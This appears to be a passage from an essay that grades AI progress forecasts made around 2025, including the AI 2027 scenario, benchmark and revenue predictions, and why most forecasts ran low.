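*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story rather than giving a set of probabilities, so scoring it means comparing the pace of events with its timeline. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in a figure cited by Todd that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as described. That is a good record for a scenario that many people considered extreme. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion.

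At a constant 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between early and late 2028. So when its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 after all, he was expecting progress to speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside other alarmed researchers, but notes that even within the AI safety community most people expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

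The 70% to 90% figure also averages over very different things. As Naam's comparison showed, the scenario was far too optimistic about the length of research tasks that agents could complete reliably. As Todd notes, it described what its authors thought most likely at the time, but their median dates were later, so not all of its successes count as successes for their forecasts.

### Faster models, a familiar economy

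Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd judges that they were right. A model can gain 50 points on a programming test within a year without any employer changing the way it operates. Adoption takes time, and much of the work in an economy isn't covered by any benchmark.

The AI companies' revenue is an exception among the economic measures, because it grew much faster than expected. However, $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of American GDP, so even a large error in forecasting that revenue hardly affects a forecast for the whole economy. The share of work done with AI's help was also slightly higher than expected, but it includes tasks that people would have finished anyway, with AI doing only a minor part.

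### Why the forecasts ran low

Todd explained his mathematics forecast by saying that he had read percentages as if they were linear. That explanation fits any benchmark where scores started near zero, but it can't explain the errors about revenue or time horizons. Those quantities aren't capped at 100%, and forecasters can extend a doubling time without using log-odds.

Relying on an older, slower trend explains more of the errors. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra's forecasts did much the same. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. If a forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to continue at 8 or 15 index points a year, an estimate of 11.5 has the smallest expected squared error, even though it will match neither outcome.

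The forecasts that turned out too low are not independent evidence, because most of them covered the same 18 months and depended on whether the same acceleration lasted. If progress had returned to its old rate, nearly all of them would have been too high, and people would now be writing about the hype of 2025. A long list of underestimates from one period is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it appears.

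New methods caused the largest errors. Hanson's respondents were extrapolating from the decades before large language models, and the MATH forecasters did not foresee how much written reasoning and majority voting would raise scores. The AI Digest's respondents had an easier task, because many of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3's scores and only had to estimate how much an existing method would improve in a year. Forecasting 2054 from 2024 is much harder, because most of the methods that will matter do not exist yet.

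### Who keeps the score

Todd was one of the forecasters on the panel he scored, though he reports his own failures in detail. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the AI Digest survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and the survey's questions tracked the view of the future in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario. These ties don't make the scores wrong, since anyone can look up a benchmark result, but they give the scorers some freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

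The choice of questions probably matters more. Forecasting questions need answers that people can check by a certain date, so many concern benchmarks with automatic scoring, where reinforcement learning works best. Far fewer concern housework or management, and a record built mainly from benchmarks will make forecasters look too cautious about AI in general.

A different choice of questions can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By 4 September, it had settled five of its 11 predictions. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. Predictions usually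 get attention because they are about something dramatic happening soon, so the ones that fail are too early.

The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd instead measured how late company leaders' predictions were, and found that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. By that measure they were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic.

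Even the meaning of a forecast can be disputed. In one LEAP question, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the published report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. After a critic writing as titotal objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*.
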